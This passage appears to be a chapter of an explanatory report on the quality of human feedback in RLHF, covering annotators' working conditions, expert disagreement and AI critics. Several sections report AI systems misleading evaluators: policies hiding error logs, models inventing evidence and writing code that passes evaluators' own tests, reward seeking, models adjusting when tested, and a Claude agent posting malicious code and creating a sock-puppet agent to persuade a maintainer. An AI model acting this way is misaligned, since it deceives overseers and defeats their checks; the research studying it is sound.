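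That 44% is a share of researchers, not of answers, and it could be too high or too low. Velutharambath and colleagues recruited through social media, mailing lists and emails to authors, so researchers who had encountered the problem may have been more likely to reply. But 60% of respondents with more than five years' experience had noticed AI use, which suggests that newer researchers may miss it. Nine of the 155 respondents said they had used AI to fill in parts of this survey.

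Prolific concluded from its own research that chatbots are not yet infiltrating online survey data, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026). But the company studied participants with high approval ratings, who are probably more careful than average. The political scientist Sean Westwood also pointed out that Prolific has a financial stake in the outcome, and that outsiders cannot verify its claims because it has not shared its authenticity checker.

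None of these figures can be applied directly to comparisons. Choosing between two answers takes one click, so an annotator in a hurry needs a chatbot less than one who must write a paragraph. But comparing two long answers carefully takes a lot of reading, and many projects also ask for written reasons, so annotators may still turn to a chatbot.

Dismissals are also a poor guide to how many raters use AI, because they count only the people who were caught. In press interviews excerpted on a web forum by the user Infrapink, a worker called Alice claims that only "the sloppiest of users" get caught. Another, called Bob, used AI illicitly on the training platform Outlier and was then promoted to a job that included catching others. He looked for chatbots in screenshots of workers' desktops, which monitoring software took at random intervals. He recalled that managers wavered between tolerating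 AI and banning it.

### Time, training and pay

Working conditions give annotators reasons to guess or take shortcuts. The trade union Communications Workers of America and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed people who do this kind of work. Among those whose tasks came with an estimated completion time, more than half said it was often too short to do the task accurately. Of all respondents, 87% said they regularly received tasks without adequate training for them, and only 23% had health insurance through their employer.

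Annotators with too little time or too little training could produce the labels that Ghafouri and colleagues worry about. Those in a hurry may go by whatever they notice first, and those with no clear standard for "helpful" or "harmful" have to invent one. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend realistic time limits and concrete criteria with examples, and suggest that annotators should not earn less for thinking carefully.

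Low hourly pay is only part of the explanation, because some of the work pays well. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, follows a writer under the pseudonym Katya. After losing work to AI, she answered an advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour or more, which led her to Mercor. She liked the job and thought the pay was good, but the project stopped without warning two days after she started, and Mercor later cancelled it.

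Her next job offer was to rate a chatbot's conversations with users on criteria such as tone and how well it followed instructions. The offer arrived on a Sunday evening, and the training call was 45 minutes after she signed the contract. She was afraid that this project would vanish too, so she worked until she could no longer stay awake. If an annotator's state affects their choices, the effect is likely to show in ratings made under such conditions.

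Others value the stability. In the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, a man who checks AI-generated videos for errors says the job lets him keep freelancing as a journalist in his free time, though he feels he isn't using his journalism skills in the job itself.

These accounts come from people who chose to speak. The union and TechEquity campaign on behalf of workers, and workers with complaints may have been more willing to answer their survey. Cox's article invites people who review prompts for AI companies to get in touch, which may also attract the dissatisfied. But other workers may have stayed silent out of fear, since most of those in the article about Katya asked for pseudonyms because they were afraid of retaliation.

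The survey and interviews also do not compare labels produced under good and bad working conditions. Short deadlines and insecure work plausibly lower the quality of preference data, but this evidence cannot show by how much. A data vendor could test the effect of deadlines by giving randomly chosen annotators more time and checking whether they contradict themselves less often.

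## Wrong answers that look right: the 2024 experiment with time-limited evaluators

Even honest, rested and well-paid annotators can misjudge some tasks. The annotators who judged the simulated robot hand described at the start thought it was grasping an object when it was not. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

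Annotators had to guess from a flat image whether the simulated hand was holding the object, and the reward model learned only from their approval. The white lines gave them better evidence but would not help someone who has all the evidence and too little time to work through it, such as a reader with three minutes to check a claim against a long article. A 2024 experiment put evaluators in this position, and other researchers have since disputed what its results mean.

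### When evaluators see only part of the work

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) generalises the robot hand's problem. In its model, evaluators see part of what the policy did, fill in the rest from their own beliefs, and then choose between two pieces of work using the logistic formula from the first section. Let J be the true average value of a policy's work, and J_obs the average value evaluators would estimate from what they see. Ordinary RLHF maximises J_obs.

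Evaluators can err in both directions. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which they overestimate the work, counting zero whenever they don't, and E⁻ the average amount by which they underestimate it. Lang and colleagues compare the policy that looks best with the policy that really is best, and define two ways in which it can go wrong:

- Deceptive inflation means that E⁺ and J_obs are both higher. The policy looks better partly because evaluators overrate it more.
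- Overjustification means that E⁻ and J are both lower. Evaluators underrate the policy less, but its work is worth less.

They prove that if the policy that looks best is not really the best, and the best one does not look best, at least one of these failures must occur. The theorem assumes that what happened fully determines what evaluators see. The reason is short. The errors account for the whole difference between apparent and true value:

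J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻

The policy that looks best has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the policy that is best, so its J_obs − J is larger. Because this difference equals overestimation minus underestimation, the policy that looks best must lead to more overestimation or less underestimation. More overestimation combined with a higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and less underestimation combined with a lower J is overjustification.

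In one of the paper's examples, an AI assistant installs software and can hide error messages from the log that evaluators read. As an illustration with invented values, suppose a successful installation is worth 10 points, a failure with a visible error −4, and a hidden failure −6, because the user doesn't find out. If half of all attempts succeed, showing errors is worth 3 points on average and hiding them is worth 2.

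When the log contains no message about the package, evaluators might think the assistant skipped it, which is worth 0 points, or that it hid a failure. If they put the chance of a hidden failure at 20%, they value the empty log at −1.2 points. Hiding errors then appears worth 4.4 points and showing them 3, so training favours hiding them. Showing errors looks better only if evaluators put the chance of a hidden failure above two thirds.

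Overjustification arises when evaluators are too suspicious. If they assume that a log with no output means the assistant did nothing, the assistant learns to print long logs that they would rather not read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

The theorem does not give the size of the loss, and the examples use simulated evaluators whose beliefs never change. Real annotators might learn to distrust an empty log. The paper notes that evaluators who knew exactly how the policy behaves would judge it correctly on average, which suggests that occasional thorough checks could help. It also reports tests of a version of RLHF that takes the evaluators' beliefs into account. In three of four simulated cases, this version found the best policy where ordinary RLHF did not, but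 it requires developers to know what evaluators believe.

### Three minutes per question, ten minutes per program

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied evaluators who had the relevant material but little time. The study used two tasks with known correct answers.

In the first task, a model answered a question about a passage. The passages averaged 5,000 tokens, which takes about 15 minutes to read. The model had to choose between the correct answer and a tempting wrong one, and argue for its choice. In the second task, a model wrote a Python program to solve an algorithmic problem. A program counted as correct if it passed all of the benchmark's tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

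The researchers used two models with 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 for the questions and DeepSeek-Coder for the programs. After some training on examples, each went through reinforcement learning with one of these rewards:

- **Questions, task-specific:** a reward model trained on people's judgments of answers and arguments from an earlier study.
- **Questions, general:** a reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena.
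- **Programs:** 1 point if the program passed the two simplest tests for the problem, and 0 otherwise.

The program reward was used in place of human judgment because no dataset of human judgments was large enough. In a pilot study, people checked programs by writing an average of 2.4 simple tests. The reward correlated with evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between evaluators. True correctness correlated with those verdicts at only 0.49.

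New evaluators then judged answers from before and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which were which. Wen and colleagues used these verdicts only to measure the effect of training. For the questions, they used 35 native English speakers from Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had the passage and three minutes per answer. For the programs, they used 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering, who had ten minutes per answer and could run the code on their own tests. They had hired 45 people for the questions and 20 for the programs, but dropped those who were careless, agreed blindly or seemed to be submitting a chatbot's verdicts.

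Evaluators earned $3 for a correct verdict on a question and $1.50 for any other. For programs, they earned $9 if they were right and fully confident, $1 if they were wrong and fully confident, and $2 if they said they were unsure. Someone with no idea could therefore make $5 on average by claiming full confidence. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the stated confidence levels unreliable. But the payments were the same before and after training, so the payments don't explain why evaluators did worse afterwards.

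| | Questions, task-specific | Questions, general | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluation error before | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Evaluation error after | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| False positive rate before | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| False positive rate after | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted, and the researchers calculated it only for questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. After training with the task-specific reward, evaluators choosing between two options were wrong 58.5% of the time, more often than if they had guessed at random.

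In that setting, the false positive rate rose by 24.1 points, but approval rose by only 6.0. Together with the increase in errors, this implies that evaluators also rejected more of the correct answers, and so had become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones rather than simply more trusting.

The evaluators also kept trying. They used the full three minutes on questions both before and after the model's training, and spent slightly longer on the programs it wrote after training (558 seconds, against 540). On questions, error rates rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward and 76% with the general one, so a few gullible people cannot explain the results. The result for programs is less certain because it depends on ten people, although error rates rose for nine of them.

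### How the wrong answers became convincing

Before reinforcement learning, the question-answering model's arguments often had obvious flaws. Some began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, and the evidence it made up was sometimes nonsensical. After training, it still made up evidence, but the evidence fitted the argument. On one question about open-access journals, it supported the wrong answer with invented statistics, which convinced an evaluator. It also picked real sentences from the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer. The preference for assertive answers described earlier may have made confident arguments more persuasive, but these answers also included what looked like proof.

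After training, the model's wrong programs tended to pass all of the three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, whereas the earlier ones typically failed the first. In one case, the later program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier one. Evaluators could find the mistake in the earlier program because it was in a clearly separated checking function. The later program's nested loops were hard to follow, so evaluators relied on their own tests, all of which the program passed.

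Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. Similar probes had scored 99.3%, on a measure where guessing gives 50%, when tested on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. On the new model, the probe did little better than guessing. One possible reason is that the new model had no internal record of a deception. Training had favoured programs that pass simple tests, and the model may have had no internal sign that these programs failed harder ones. "Mislead" therefore describes the effect on evaluators, and the experiment does not show that the model intended it.

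As a control, the researchers trained models with true correctness as the reward. These models answered correctly more often, and their false positive rate rose much less than with the other rewards. This supports the researchers' view that the other rewards caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself. It doesn't show whether those rewards were flawed in the same way as real human feedback.

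### What the reward model received

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that they were not. The researchers had planned to build on the experiment, but became suspicious when their trained models chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time, so they examined the original code.

They found that neither reward model for the questions received the passage. Each got the question, the two options and the model's answer with its argument, so it could not tell an invented quotation from a real one and could only score how plausible the argument sounded. The original paper's appendix lists these inputs without the passage, but the paper does not discuss the omission.

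The policy also lacked information, because the code cut its input to 482 tokens, about a tenth of an average passage. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions, and it classified 86% to 88% of the shortened ones as not containing enough to settle the question. The original model's accuracy was about 52% before reinforcement learning with the general reward and 50% after it, the rate expected from guessing. When a policy cannot find the answer and its reward model cannot check it, training can teach the policy little except how to sound right.

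Chandna and colleagues made three changes and repeated the training with the general reward. They gave both the policy and the reward model the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, which can take longer inputs, and rewrote the prompts so that the policy reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose along with the reward, reaching about 70%. Reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without doing what its developers wanted, disappeared.

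The researchers attribute the original result entirely to the missing text, but their follow-up test does not support this. When they removed the text again and kept the new model and prompts, accuracy fell back to near chance, but they still found no reward hacking. The missing text evidently explains why the policy couldn't learn the right answers. The new model or the new prompts must have contributed to the disappearance of reward hacking, but the researchers did not test the two changes separately.

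Chandna and colleagues also define reward hacking narrowly, requiring accuracy to fall as the reward rises. A policy whose accuracy stays at chance could still become more convincing, and the original experiment found something close to this. Ruling this out would require a new study with human evaluators, which Chandna and colleagues did not run. They also did not repeat the training with the task-specific reward or on programs.

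On the programming task, they point out that the experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's output to 384 tokens. The limit may have encouraged dense code, which would explain some of the tangled programs even if nothing in the training pushed the model to mislead. The reward also came from a weak automatic check, not a model of people's choices, so this part of the experiment is better evidence about optimising against a few easy tests than about RLHF.

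### The reply and what survives

The original team replied that imperfect rewards were part of the design. They had neither instructed the models to deceive nor rewarded deception directly, and they had withheld the passage to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. They added that popular training software often shortens inputs and that many companies cannot afford to train on long ones. They argued that whether a behaviour counts as intended is a matter of degree, and that the experiment still shows unintended deception.

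The comparison with hurried people is only partly convincing. Someone with three minutes can at least search the passage for a suspicious quotation, and the experiment's own evaluators had the passage in front of them, but the reward model could not do this. Wen and colleagues also presented their method as standard, yet a developer who noticed that most prompts lacked the information needed to answer them would normally see this as a fault to fix.

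The human results still hold after the repeat experiment, however. Models learned to produce arguments that were scored highly by a reward model without access to the passage, and people who had the passage then accepted more of the models' wrong answers. A model that learns to persuade a poor judge can evidently persuade a better one too. This matters wherever a reward model lacks information that annotators would need, but the experiment cannot show how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. The models were also small and old by current standards, and nobody tested whether evaluators with an hour, or with expert knowledge of the subject, would have been fooled as often.

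*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top satisfaction rating, but misleading language also became more common. On questions about politics, the model used about 10% more weasel words and 6% more empty rhetoric. These are signs of evasive writing, which is related to, but different from, wrong answers that people believe.

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), researchers rewarded small Qwen models only for changing a listener's belief. After 100 training steps, the average number of claims the models made up per game against stubborn listeners rose from about one to more than six. This is an extreme case, since ordinary developers do not reward persuasion alone, but it resembles training a policy with a judge who cannot check any facts.

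In a small experiment, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found no evidence that AI assistants were more persuasive when they argued for true claims than for false ones. Assistants with a record of being helpful were more persuasive than unhelpful ones, and could still convince people of a false answer. An annotator who has learned to trust a model may therefore be easier to mislead when it is wrong.

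### High scores instead of help

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2017 post about the robot hand, returned to the subject in November 2026 in a series of public lectures in Toronto hosted by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), both men consider RLHF a temporary fix because training gives models an incentive to score highly but does not teach them to really help people. Hinton added that producing answers people like does not ensure that a system is pursuing the goals its developers intended.

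Christiano's example involved an AI agent rather than a chatbot. During a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a Claude agent posted malicious code to a public software project. It then created a second agent that posed as a user and tried to persuade the project's maintainer that the request was reasonable. The incident shows that a current model can deceive someone who is checking its work. It doesn't show that human feedback taught the model to do so, because the maintainer was an obstacle to the agent's task and not an annotator whose ratings had shaped the agent.

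Reward hacking, where a model scores highly for the wrong behaviour, remains a practical problem. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, note that developers still describe it in their own reports on recent leading models. Unlike the robot hand, a model may now take the evaluator into account. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Gibbs (2026) reports Christiano as saying that AI systems can recognise when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator is looking for.

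Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, calls this reward seeking and distinguishes it from reward hacking. A reward-seeking model reasons about what will score well and acts accordingly, whereas the robot hand hacked its reward without any notion of an evaluator. A reward-seeking model may behave well as long as it expects a grader to catch it cheating. Its good behaviour depends on how capable it thinks the grader is, so approval from annotators is weak evidence of what it would do on work they cannot check.

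Christiano thinks that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, according to the summary in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) of an interview published a few days after the lectures. But he thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under human control.

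## When experts are the annotators: research reports, legal work and safety proposals

The evaluators in the 2024 experiment had three or ten minutes per answer, and few were specialists in what they were reading. Developers can hire experts instead. Four studies from 2026 used expert annotators for research reports, legal documents, business advice and proposals for AI safety research.

The experts often disagreed too. Annotators may disagree because they lack knowledge, have too little time, or want different things from an answer. Hiring better-qualified people helps with the first problem, but not necessarily with the other two.

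### Specialists reading research reports

"Deep research" systems search the scientific literature and write long reports with citations. To see how well experts could judge these reports, Hwang, Naik and colleagues hired four computer science specialists and one mathematics specialist through Upwork, at an average of $31 an hour (*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, 2026). An expert read three systems' reports on the same computer science question and awarded gold, silver and bronze medals according to their own preference, with ties allowed. Each task took 45 to 50 minutes.

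For each of 200 questions, two experts ranked three reports, and each ranking yields three pairwise comparisons. The two experts made the same choice in 55.0% of these comparisons. Because ties were allowed, chance agreement would be 33%, rather than 50%, if all three outcomes were equally common.

Much of the disagreement was about ties. The 55.0% figure counts a disagreement whenever one expert declared a tie and the other picked a winner. Hwang and colleagues report that giving half credit in these cases raises agreement to 82.9%, but half credit on the remaining 45% could raise it to 77.5% at most. Full credit could produce the reported figure, and if they used it, the experts picked opposite winners in only about 17% of comparisons.

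Agreement also depended on how much the systems differed. It was 73.1% when the experts compared reports from the best and worst systems, but 55.3% for the best two. An agreement rate therefore depends on the answers being compared as well as on the annotators. In RLHF, annotators often compare two answers from the same model, which may differ even less.

### When annotators know the exact topic

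A computer scientist may know little about a particular question in computer science. Hwang and colleagues therefore ran two smaller tests. In one, four "near-experts" judged reports on questions in or near their own fields. In the other, all five annotators served as "deep experts", writing questions on topics they knew intimately and then judging reports on those questions. In both tests, the annotators also rated qualities such as relevance and citations separately, which raised the time needed to judge three reports to 90 minutes.

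The researchers compared these judgments with an AI grader's scores. The grader's overall score matched near-experts' preferences in 65.0% of 60 comparisons and deep experts' preferences in 57.3% of 75. On relevance, however, it matched deep experts more often (54.7%, against 43.3% for near-experts). With so few comparisons, differences of this size could be due to chance.

In a follow-up, annotators reviewed 151 cases in which they and the AI grader had disagreed about relevance. They could keep their own judgment, switch to the grader's, or call the difference subjective. Near-experts and deep experts each kept their own judgment roughly 15% to 17% of the time. But near-experts were more likely to switch to the grader's judgment, while deep experts were more likely to call the difference subjective.

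Near-experts may have deferred to the grader because it pointed out details they had not known about, or because they were less able to tell when its explanation was wrong. The study cannot separate these possibilities. In the two smaller tests, only one person judged each question, so the study also does not show whether deep experts agree with each other more than near-experts do.

### Why preferences rank systems better than single answers

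Hwang and colleagues found that expert preferences were more useful for ranking whole systems than for judging individual reports. The Kendall correlation between the AI grader's scores and the experts' preferences was 0.40 for the six systems but 0.25 for individual reports, on a scale where 1 means two rankings match and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

Averaging explains most of this. Suppose experts prefer system A's report to system B's on 60% of questions. A single comparison then favours B 40% of the time, but a majority of 100 independent comparisons favours A about 97% of the time.

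Averaging the experts' judgments does not remove an influence that affects all of them. The experts ranked the research assistant Elicit fifth of the six systems, while the AI grader ranked it second. The researchers suspect that putting all the reports in the same format made Elicit's harder to follow. Without Elicit, the correlation between the experts' and the AI grader's judgments of whole systems rose to 0.70.

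A ranking of systems is enough to choose a product, but a reward model must learn which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Because it learns from many comparisons, random errors partly cancel for features that recur, such as missing citations. A factual mistake that occurs in only one report may get just one or two labels, too few for random errors to cancel.

### Comparisons and rubrics in legal work

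Experts can also grade one answer at a time against a rubric. *JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods using 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. The 30 tasks were typical of work at large commercial law firms, such as outlining a reply brief or finding the contract terms that a takeover would trigger.

Legal writing has no answer key, so the researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 to write documents that were excellent, good or intermediate in six respects, including precision, analytical depth and the handling of ambiguity. For each task, a lawyer either compared three documents in pairs or scored each against a rubric that other legal experts had written. The researchers then checked how often the judgments matched the intended order.

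| | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Rank correlation after pooling lawyers' judgments | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

Comparisons did better and took less than half as long. But the near-perfect correlation comes from pooling the judgments of about 17 lawyers per task. A single comparison recovered the intended order only two thirds of the time.

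Length also explains much of the result. The document meant to be better was longer in 99.3% of pairs, so the lawyers could have found the intended order without judging the legal content. To test this, Yang and colleagues replaced the weaker document in 300 pairs with one longer than the excellent document and asked 12 of the lawyers to judge the pairs again. They chose the excellent document 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%.

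Yang and colleagues separate the effect of length, L, from the effect of everything else, Q, by assuming that length helps the excellent document when it is longer as much as it hurts when it is shorter:

0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L

0.437 = 0.5 + Q − L

This gives L = 0.133 and Q = 0.070. With length balanced, the lawyers would choose the excellent document only about 57% of the time. The estimate is rough, and some of L may be legitimate, because a longer document can contain more useful analysis. Rewriting the weaker document may also have improved it in other ways.

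The lawyers' speed is another reason for caution. In half of the pairs, the longer document had at least 595 more words than the shorter one. At 250 words a minute, those extra words alone would take 2.4 minutes to read, longer than the median comparison took. Each document appeared in two comparisons, so the lawyers had often read one or both already, but some may have relied on length or general impression.

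The rubrics' poor results may be due more to these particular rubrics than to rubrics in general. On about three quarters of the criteria, documents of different intended quality received the same score, so the criteria may have missed much of what the researchers had varied. The better document was almost always the longer one, so the low score of 54.2% also means that the rubrics had little bias towards length, unlike those in the rubric experiment described earlier. A rubric also records why one document scored higher, which a comparison does not.

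Writing a better rubric may be difficult, because experts cannot always explain how they judge. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, edited a small Llama model to imitate each of nine experts who had scored business proposals. Giving the model an expert's stated criteria as well as their professional background made its scores less accurate for seven of the nine. The experts described their criteria after scoring, so they may have been rationalising. The editing technique may also have been bad at turning written rules into behaviour.

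More experience did not help the lawyers recover the intended order. Those with four to seven years' experience picked the document intended to be better in 74.3% of comparisons, and those with at least 20 years did so in 55.7%. The most senior group had only seven people, so the difference may be due to chance. These senior lawyers may also have been less impressed by length, in which case their lower score would reflect better judgment.

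### Human and AI scores for business advice

The experts in Arnal, Denfir and colleagues' *EuroExec* (2026) had far more time. The 47 specialists in finance, marketing, business and product management wrote 413 questions from their own professional experience. For each question, two of them independently judged six models' answers, which took each person about five hours. They scored every answer on five general qualities, checked it against a list of requirements written by the question's author, and ranked the six answers.

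Two experts' rankings had an average Kendall correlation of 0.34, which means they put about 67% of pairs in the same order. They agreed somewhat more on the checklists, at 0.43. An AI grader, DeepSeek V4 Pro, agreed with individual experts' rankings more than the experts agreed with each other, with a correlation of 0.47, or about 74% of pairs in the same order.

| | Experts' score (1–5) | AI's score (1–5) | Experts' checklist | AI's checklist |
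|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.14 | 4.54 | 61.9% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.91 | 4.11 | 58.4% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.78 | 3.86 | 51.5% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.64 | 3.45 | 47.5% | 39.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.41 | 3.22 | 42.9% | 34.5% |
| Mistral Large | 3.04 | 2.72 | 37.8% | 27.2% |

The AI grader ranked the models in the same order as the experts did but exaggerated the differences. The gap between the first and last model was 1.82 points on the grader's scale and 1.10 on the experts'. Arnal and colleagues argue that this exaggeration inflated the correlation, but a rank correlation depends only on order, so exaggeration alone cannot have inflated it.

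A simpler explanation is that the AI grader was more consistent than the experts. Suppose each expert picks the generally favoured answer 79% of the time, independently of the others. Two experts would then agree on about 67% of pairs, while a grader that picks the favoured answer 91% of the time would agree with each expert on about 74%. But a consistent grader can still repeat the same mistakes, and its judgments hide how much people disagree.

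In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students of English and psychology chose between stories by reasoning models and stories by models not trained to reason. Their agreement was barely better than chance, and the researchers' checks suggested that this reflected differences in taste rather than carelessness. The reasoning models' stories received 55.2% of the students' votes, but an AI grader preferred them in 98.3% of pairs. A reward model that could distinguish the stories only by the type of model that wrote them would score the reasoning models' stories 0.2 higher if trained on the students' choices, and 4.1 higher if trained on the AI grader's.

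The business experts did agree when the difference was large. For 33 questions, the question's author also wrote an answer, and other experts judged it blind alongside the models' answers. They ranked it first 74% of the time. These answers also met 94.9% of the checklist requirements, but that is less impressive because the same people had written the checklists.

### How TASTE found cases where experts agree

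Agreement among annotators is especially important when nobody can check the answer. In *TASTE*, published in August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton tested whether AI models could predict which AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Anthropic explains that human judgment has to serve as the ground truth for such tasks, so the team looked for cases where people agree.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three proposals for each of 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience judged them. Four researchers separately scored the proposals for each question from 1 to 5 and stated their confidence. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

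Baig and colleagues report that researchers agreed on which proposal was better 53% of the time before discussion, and 68% of the time after discussion when only strongly confident judgments were counted. Most of the increase depended on this filtering. Across all confidence levels, agreement fell slightly after discussion, to 49%. Among strongly confident judgments, it had been 59% before discussion.

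Counting only cases where a researcher's scores differed by at least two points raised agreement to 83%, but left fewer than 20 comparisons. To get more, the team also paired proposals written for different questions. It kept a pair if the same researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart, and it used each proposal in at most ten pairs. This left 92 pairs, and one researcher supplied the labels for 38 of them.

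The team then estimated how often other experts would match the labels on these pairs, using scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the person who supplied the label. For most pairs, the two proposals' scores could come from different people. The preferences implied by these scores matched the label 77% of the time, but the estimate ranged from 70% to 82% depending on which pairs the team dropped to meet the ten-pair limit.

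The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, narrowly above chance. The other leading models scored as low as about 41%, and none did clearly better than guessing. Guessing on 92 pairs would usually produce a score between 40% and 60%, so the test cannot reliably rank models within that range. The results do suggest that these models predict the labels less well than other researchers do.

The team selected pairs on which at least one researcher had a strong view, so the 77% figure is not a measure of how often safety researchers agree on ordinary proposals. Nobody carried out the proposals, so it is also unknown whether the preferred ones would lead to better research. The ten researchers came from only two organisations and may share mistaken assumptions.

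### Knowledge, time and taste

The recorded discussions offer a rare look at why experts disagree. Baig and colleagues used an AI model to sort the disagreements by cause.

| Cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as whether a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, tractability or novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
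| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Missing knowledge of earlier work accounts for only 9% of the disagreement. Expertise resolves this kind of disagreement only if it is in the right topic. Baig and colleagues recommend giving researchers proposals from their own narrow fields, which fits Hwang and colleagues' finding that near-experts defer more readily.

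Misreading depends more on time and attention. A commenter on the forum post announcing *TASTE* objected that researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, which matches the schedule in the paper. More time would probably prevent some mistakes, and discussion could too. But the business experts spent five hours on each question and still disagreed on the order of a third of the pairs.

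Experts with enough knowledge and time still differ in taste. Hwang and colleagues compared each expert's medals with their ratings of separate qualities. One expert's preferences mostly followed relevance and completeness, while another's depended heavily on whether citations supported the claims. More expertise would not settle which quality matters more. The deep experts tended to call disagreements subjective, which suggests that expertise may make people more aware that they are making a choice.

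When experts disagree because they expect different results, the disagreement falls between a difference in knowledge and a difference in taste. Whether a technique will generalise is a factual question, but experts may have no way to answer it before someone does the research. More expertise helps only if the evidence already exists.

Asking annotators about one quality at a time can reduce disagreement about taste, as it did in *Safe RLHF*, but someone still has to decide how much each quality counts.

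### What expert labels cost

Lambert's price range for human labels starts at about a dollar. Expert comparisons cost more, though not always much more. At the wages Hwang and colleagues paid, ranking three reports costs about $25, or about $8 for each of the three comparisons the ranking yields.

Yang and colleagues value their lawyers' 242 hours at about $48,500, or $16 per judgment. Some of the lawyers worked for free, so this is an estimate of what their time was worth, based on $125 an hour for those recruited through the data company Snorkel AI and $1,000 for those from law firms. At these rates, a comparison that takes the median time costs $4 from a Snorkel lawyer or $32 from a law-firm lawyer, and a rubric score costs $10 or $79.

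Reliable labels cost more because developers have to discard many judgments or ask several people. According to the schedule in *TASTE*, the researchers' scoring and discussion took about 90 hours, or roughly one hour for each pair in the final test. Grading for EuroExec took more than 4,000 hours. Arnal and colleagues paid their experts a monthly stipend comparable to early-career professional salaries.

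A large developer could afford such labels. At $8 each, one comparison for each of the 33,000 prompts behind InstructGPT's reward model would cost about $264,000 in wages, excluding fees to any company that supplied the experts. Finding people with the right knowledge may be harder than paying them. Hwang and colleagues' deep experts knew the exact topic of each question because they had written the questions, but a developer needs experts on whatever its users ask about.

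## Helping or replacing the human judge: AI critics, AI graders and machine-checked proofs

A developer that cannot find enough experts can give its annotators an AI critic that points out flaws, have an AI grader judge instead, or use an automated tool such as a proof checker. All three still leave something for people to judge.

### Critics that point out flaws

Someone told where to look can often confirm within seconds that a summary leaves out an important detail, even if they would never have noticed the omission themselves. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested whether a language model could give annotators such hints.

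The OpenAI researchers asked people to summarise some aspect of a passage and to write critiques of a model's summaries. They then trained a model to imitate both the human summaries and the critiques. In one example, a story about a quiet, hard-working king ends with thanks to "Minecraft Steve". The summary gave the setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique corrected this to a video game.

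In the main experiment, annotators listed all the flaws they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, while others also saw eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. Those with help listed about 50% more flaws. They found fault with 78% of the model's own summaries, compared with 54% for annotators working alone, and gave those summaries an average rating of 4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6.

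People shown a list of complaints might accept bad ones. To test this, the researchers had some annotators write misleading summaries, each with a subtle flaw. Other annotators found the planted flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% with it. The annotators who wrote the summaries judged 73% of the critiques written without help to be valid, and 71% of those written with help.

Help therefore made annotators more thorough and not noticeably more gullible. But because they wrote more critiques in total, they also wrote more invalid ones. Valid critiques rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, and the percentages imply that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. Annotators who had help still missed more than half of the planted flaws.

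Saunders and colleagues also compared models' ability to recognise a poor answer with their ability to explain what was wrong with it. Larger models were better at both, but the gap between the two abilities did not clearly close. A critic may therefore detect flaws that it does not describe.

### CriticGPT and the planted bugs

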